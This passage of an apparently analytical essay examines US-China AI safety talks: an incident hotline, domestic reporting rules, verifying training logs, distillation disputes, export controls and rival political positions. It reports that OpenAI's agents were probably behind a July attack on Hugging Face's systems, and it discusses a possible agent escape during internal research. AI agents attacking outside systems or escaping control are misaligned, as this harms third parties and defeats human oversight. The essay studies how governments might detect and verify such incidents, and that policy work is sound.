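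Speed matters because a deliberate attacker can also claim to have had an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but asks how either government would assure the other that an attack was not deliberate. Invented numbers show how much the timing of a warning could help. Say Chinese officials think that 20 percent of such break-ins are deliberate. After half of all accidents, Washington warns Beijing before the victim notices anything. After a deliberate attack, it does so only 5 percent of the time and otherwise claims an accident once caught. If the warning comes first, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to

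(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2 percent.

If the explanation comes only after the victim has complained, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 32 percent.

In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the American explanation would have come too late to reassure China much.

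Neither government can count on its companies to report dangerous incidents in time. No US federal law requires developers to report them, and reports under the Illinois law go to the state government. China's Interim Measures do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, and the first escape by an agent might well happen during such use. Both countries would therefore need domestic reporting rules before a hotline between them could work.

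Such rules would still leave most training logs closed, because other records can answer most of the questions that a foreign government would ask:

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | The agents' commands and messages |
| Is it still happening? | Jobs now running, and network traffic |
| Which model was responsible, and who else has a copy? | A hash of the weights and a list of sites and customers |
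| Did anyone order it? | Instructions to the agents, and staff messages |
| Why did the model do it, and will it do it again? | The training log, including checkpoints and practice tasks |

Only the last question requires the training log, and a government that needed to calm a crisis within hours would not start with that question. But it could send a hash of the company's incident records along with the warning, so that Beijing could later check that nobody had rewritten them.

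Chinese commentators have described the channel in more detail than either government did in its announcement. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would make reporting something close to a treaty obligation. It would also require verification, since someone would have to show that an unreported incident had taken place.

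Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, would base AI oversight on civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports (DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*). Aviation also offers a precedent for sharing logs. After a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, the American transport safety agency helped Chinese investigators download the cockpit voice recorder at its laboratory in Washington. International rules gave the Americans a place in the investigation because an American company had built the aircraft. The precedent is limited, though, because nobody can hide the crash of an airliner, and a training log, unlike a cockpit recording, could help a rival build a better product.

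### The dispute over copied outputs

In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, and Beijing called the charge groundless. To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains another model on them. This can transfer some of the first model's abilities for much less than they cost to create, without access to its weights.

Each side holds only part of the evidence. An American company can see that a group of accounts asked millions of systematic questions, but it can't see what the customers did with the answers. The Chinese developer's training log would show what went into its model, though perhaps not who collected the data.

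An isolated evaluation could in principle compare the American company's records with the Chinese developer's training data. The company would load, say, a million answers it had sent to the suspect accounts and another million it had sent to unrelated customers. A program that both sides had inspected would search the training data for close matches and release only the total for each group. If it found 40,000 matches for the first group and 200 for the second, that would be strong evidence that the developer had used the suspect accounts to collect training data. The second group is needed because people post AI answers online, so an honest developer could collect some by accident. Comparing hashes would miss any answers the developer had edited, even slightly.

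A Chinese firm has little reason to volunteer for such a test, since it would supply the proof if it were guilty and would have to load its training data into a machine to satisfy its accuser even if it were innocent. The obvious way to avoid the dispute is to leave it out of the first agreement, because checking a limit on the size of training runs requires chip-days and token counts but no list of documents. American negotiators could reasonably object that distillation weakens such a limit, since a firm that trains a model on a stronger model's answers needs less computing power to reach the same ability.

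### Export controls and the fear of a trap

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls again. Data centres outside China now need an American licence to rent out computing power from American chips to Chinese companies, HK01 reports. Exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a special licence unless the buyer is American. Four days earlier, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

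American officials see no contradiction between restricting chips and negotiating with China over AI. Bessent told CNBC that keeping humans in command of military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that the government was putting proper chip restrictions in place (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). His position is at least workable, since the two superpowers restricted trade and negotiated arms limits at the same time during the Cold War.

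But the controls also affect what the United States could later verify. HK01 cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that American chips would still supply about 65 percent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, nearly half of it rented abroad. American suppliers have records of many of those chips, and the rented ones are in countries that inspectors might be able to visit. If the new rules push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, the United States will slow those companies down but know less about their computing power.

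Some Chinese experts suspect the motives of Americans who want to slow AI down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke said that scientific evidence and market conditions should determine the pace of progress, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests of their own. He was responding to 30 November articles by Amodei and Altman that called for more caution. At about the same time, Amodei urged Congress to pass three bills, including the Chip Security Act, that would restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that he wants both countries to slow down and China to stay behind. His supporters could answer that a country can safely slow down only if it has a secure lead, an argument that may persuade Americans but offers China no benefit.

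Whether a limit on training runs is a trap depends on how it is set. If the largest American run used 10^26 FLOP and the largest Chinese run 3 × 10^25, holding both countries to their present size would make the American lead permanent. A common ceiling of 2 × 10^26 would let China catch up, and American companies would reach the ceiling first. Americans might then complain of a trap, unless export controls kept China so short of chips that it never reached the ceiling. Daley's agreement avoids the question by requiring notice of large runs without limiting them.

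### The American lead

The Trump administration says openly that it intends to stay ahead. After the summit, President Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but that he would not accept regulation that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Bessent argued that American laboratories have to stay at the frontier because they provide the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He also said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

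Fear of losing a lead is a serious obstacle to a joint audit, because the leading country has more to reveal. But Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution in Washington, told AFP that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, the best time to agree on verification is while American officials are confident of their lead, and a run of impressive Chinese models could end that confidence. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

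### Foreign software, military users and company secrets

Chinese authorities have told users to remove Anthropic's models for fear of American surveillance, and Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous. Each government would be just as suspicious of auditing software from the other country. The best available answer is an isolated auditing environment like Cankaya's that runs code both sides have inspected, although engineers can miss a flaw that someone has hidden well.

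Military use is harder to separate. In September US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Both armed forces could use commercial data centres, so inspections could expose military secrets, as in the earlier example of the Pentagon's 4,000 chips. Exempting declared military sites would protect those secrets but leave an obvious place for a forbidden run. Inspectors could still count the chips at an exempt site, and a strict limit on their number would reduce that risk.

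Companies also have reason to resist, since a training log shows competitors which ideas worked and which wasted money. They may also face conflicting laws. According to HK01, the American government cited six Chinese decrees issued in 2026 in a late November warning to businesses, and claimed that they let Beijing punish companies for complying with US law. This is an American interpretation made during a trade dispute, but if it is even partly right, a company with offices in both countries could break Chinese rules by answering an American auditor. Hash commitments and isolated evaluation can protect most of a log's contents, but only the two governments can shield the company from prosecution, and they would have to write that into the agreement.

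### Four political positions

Supporters of verified pacing believe that AI may soon improve itself faster than people can supervise, and that no company or country will slow down for long without evidence that its rivals are doing the same. They include more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, who signed the July letter on controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei and Altman have also called for slower or more careful development, though both continue to build frontier models. Some politicians want to go further. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A complete pause would be easier to verify than a controlled pace, because inspectors would not have to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

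Those who want to keep the American lead in AI regard it as a safety measure in itself. They believe the United States can best protect itself by having stronger models than any potential attacker, and that it would lose this advantage under international rules. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". This group can accept an incident hotline because it would not reduce the American lead. They see much less use in audits, unless the audits show that China is further along than Washington believed.

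Chinese officials say they want to cooperate on risks, without technology restrictions or opposing blocs. On 29 September Beijing said it was willing to continue the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Scholars who advise the government put development first but do not dismiss the danger. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, would aim restrictions at systems that can exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University agrees with the American companies that AI has begun to improve itself, but would rather monitor models' behavior continuously than slow development. Such monitoring might give auditors access to Chinese laboratories, if foreigners could take part.

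Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article also describes a quiet consensus among foreign policy specialists in Beijing that American hostility will return once Trump leaves office, if not sooner. Beijing therefore wants practical achievements that a later president might choose to keep. That president might keep a channel that had already prevented one misunderstanding but abandon a half-built inspection system.

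Advocates of small steps would begin with what the two sides can already do. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said in Shenzhen that early results on an easier subject, such as farm trade, could build trust for harder ones such as AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could develop arrangements with China while the federal government moved more slowly. Abiri wants the next round of talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same tests, their regulators could compare results and ask about differences. This would give them practice in questioning each other's evidence.

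This group and the supporters of pacing disagree mainly about time. The superpowers negotiated over nuclear tests for 30 years before measuring each other's explosions, and the weapons they were trying to limit changed slowly. If Xue is right that AI has already begun to improve itself, the two governments may have to work on trust and verification equipment at the same time.
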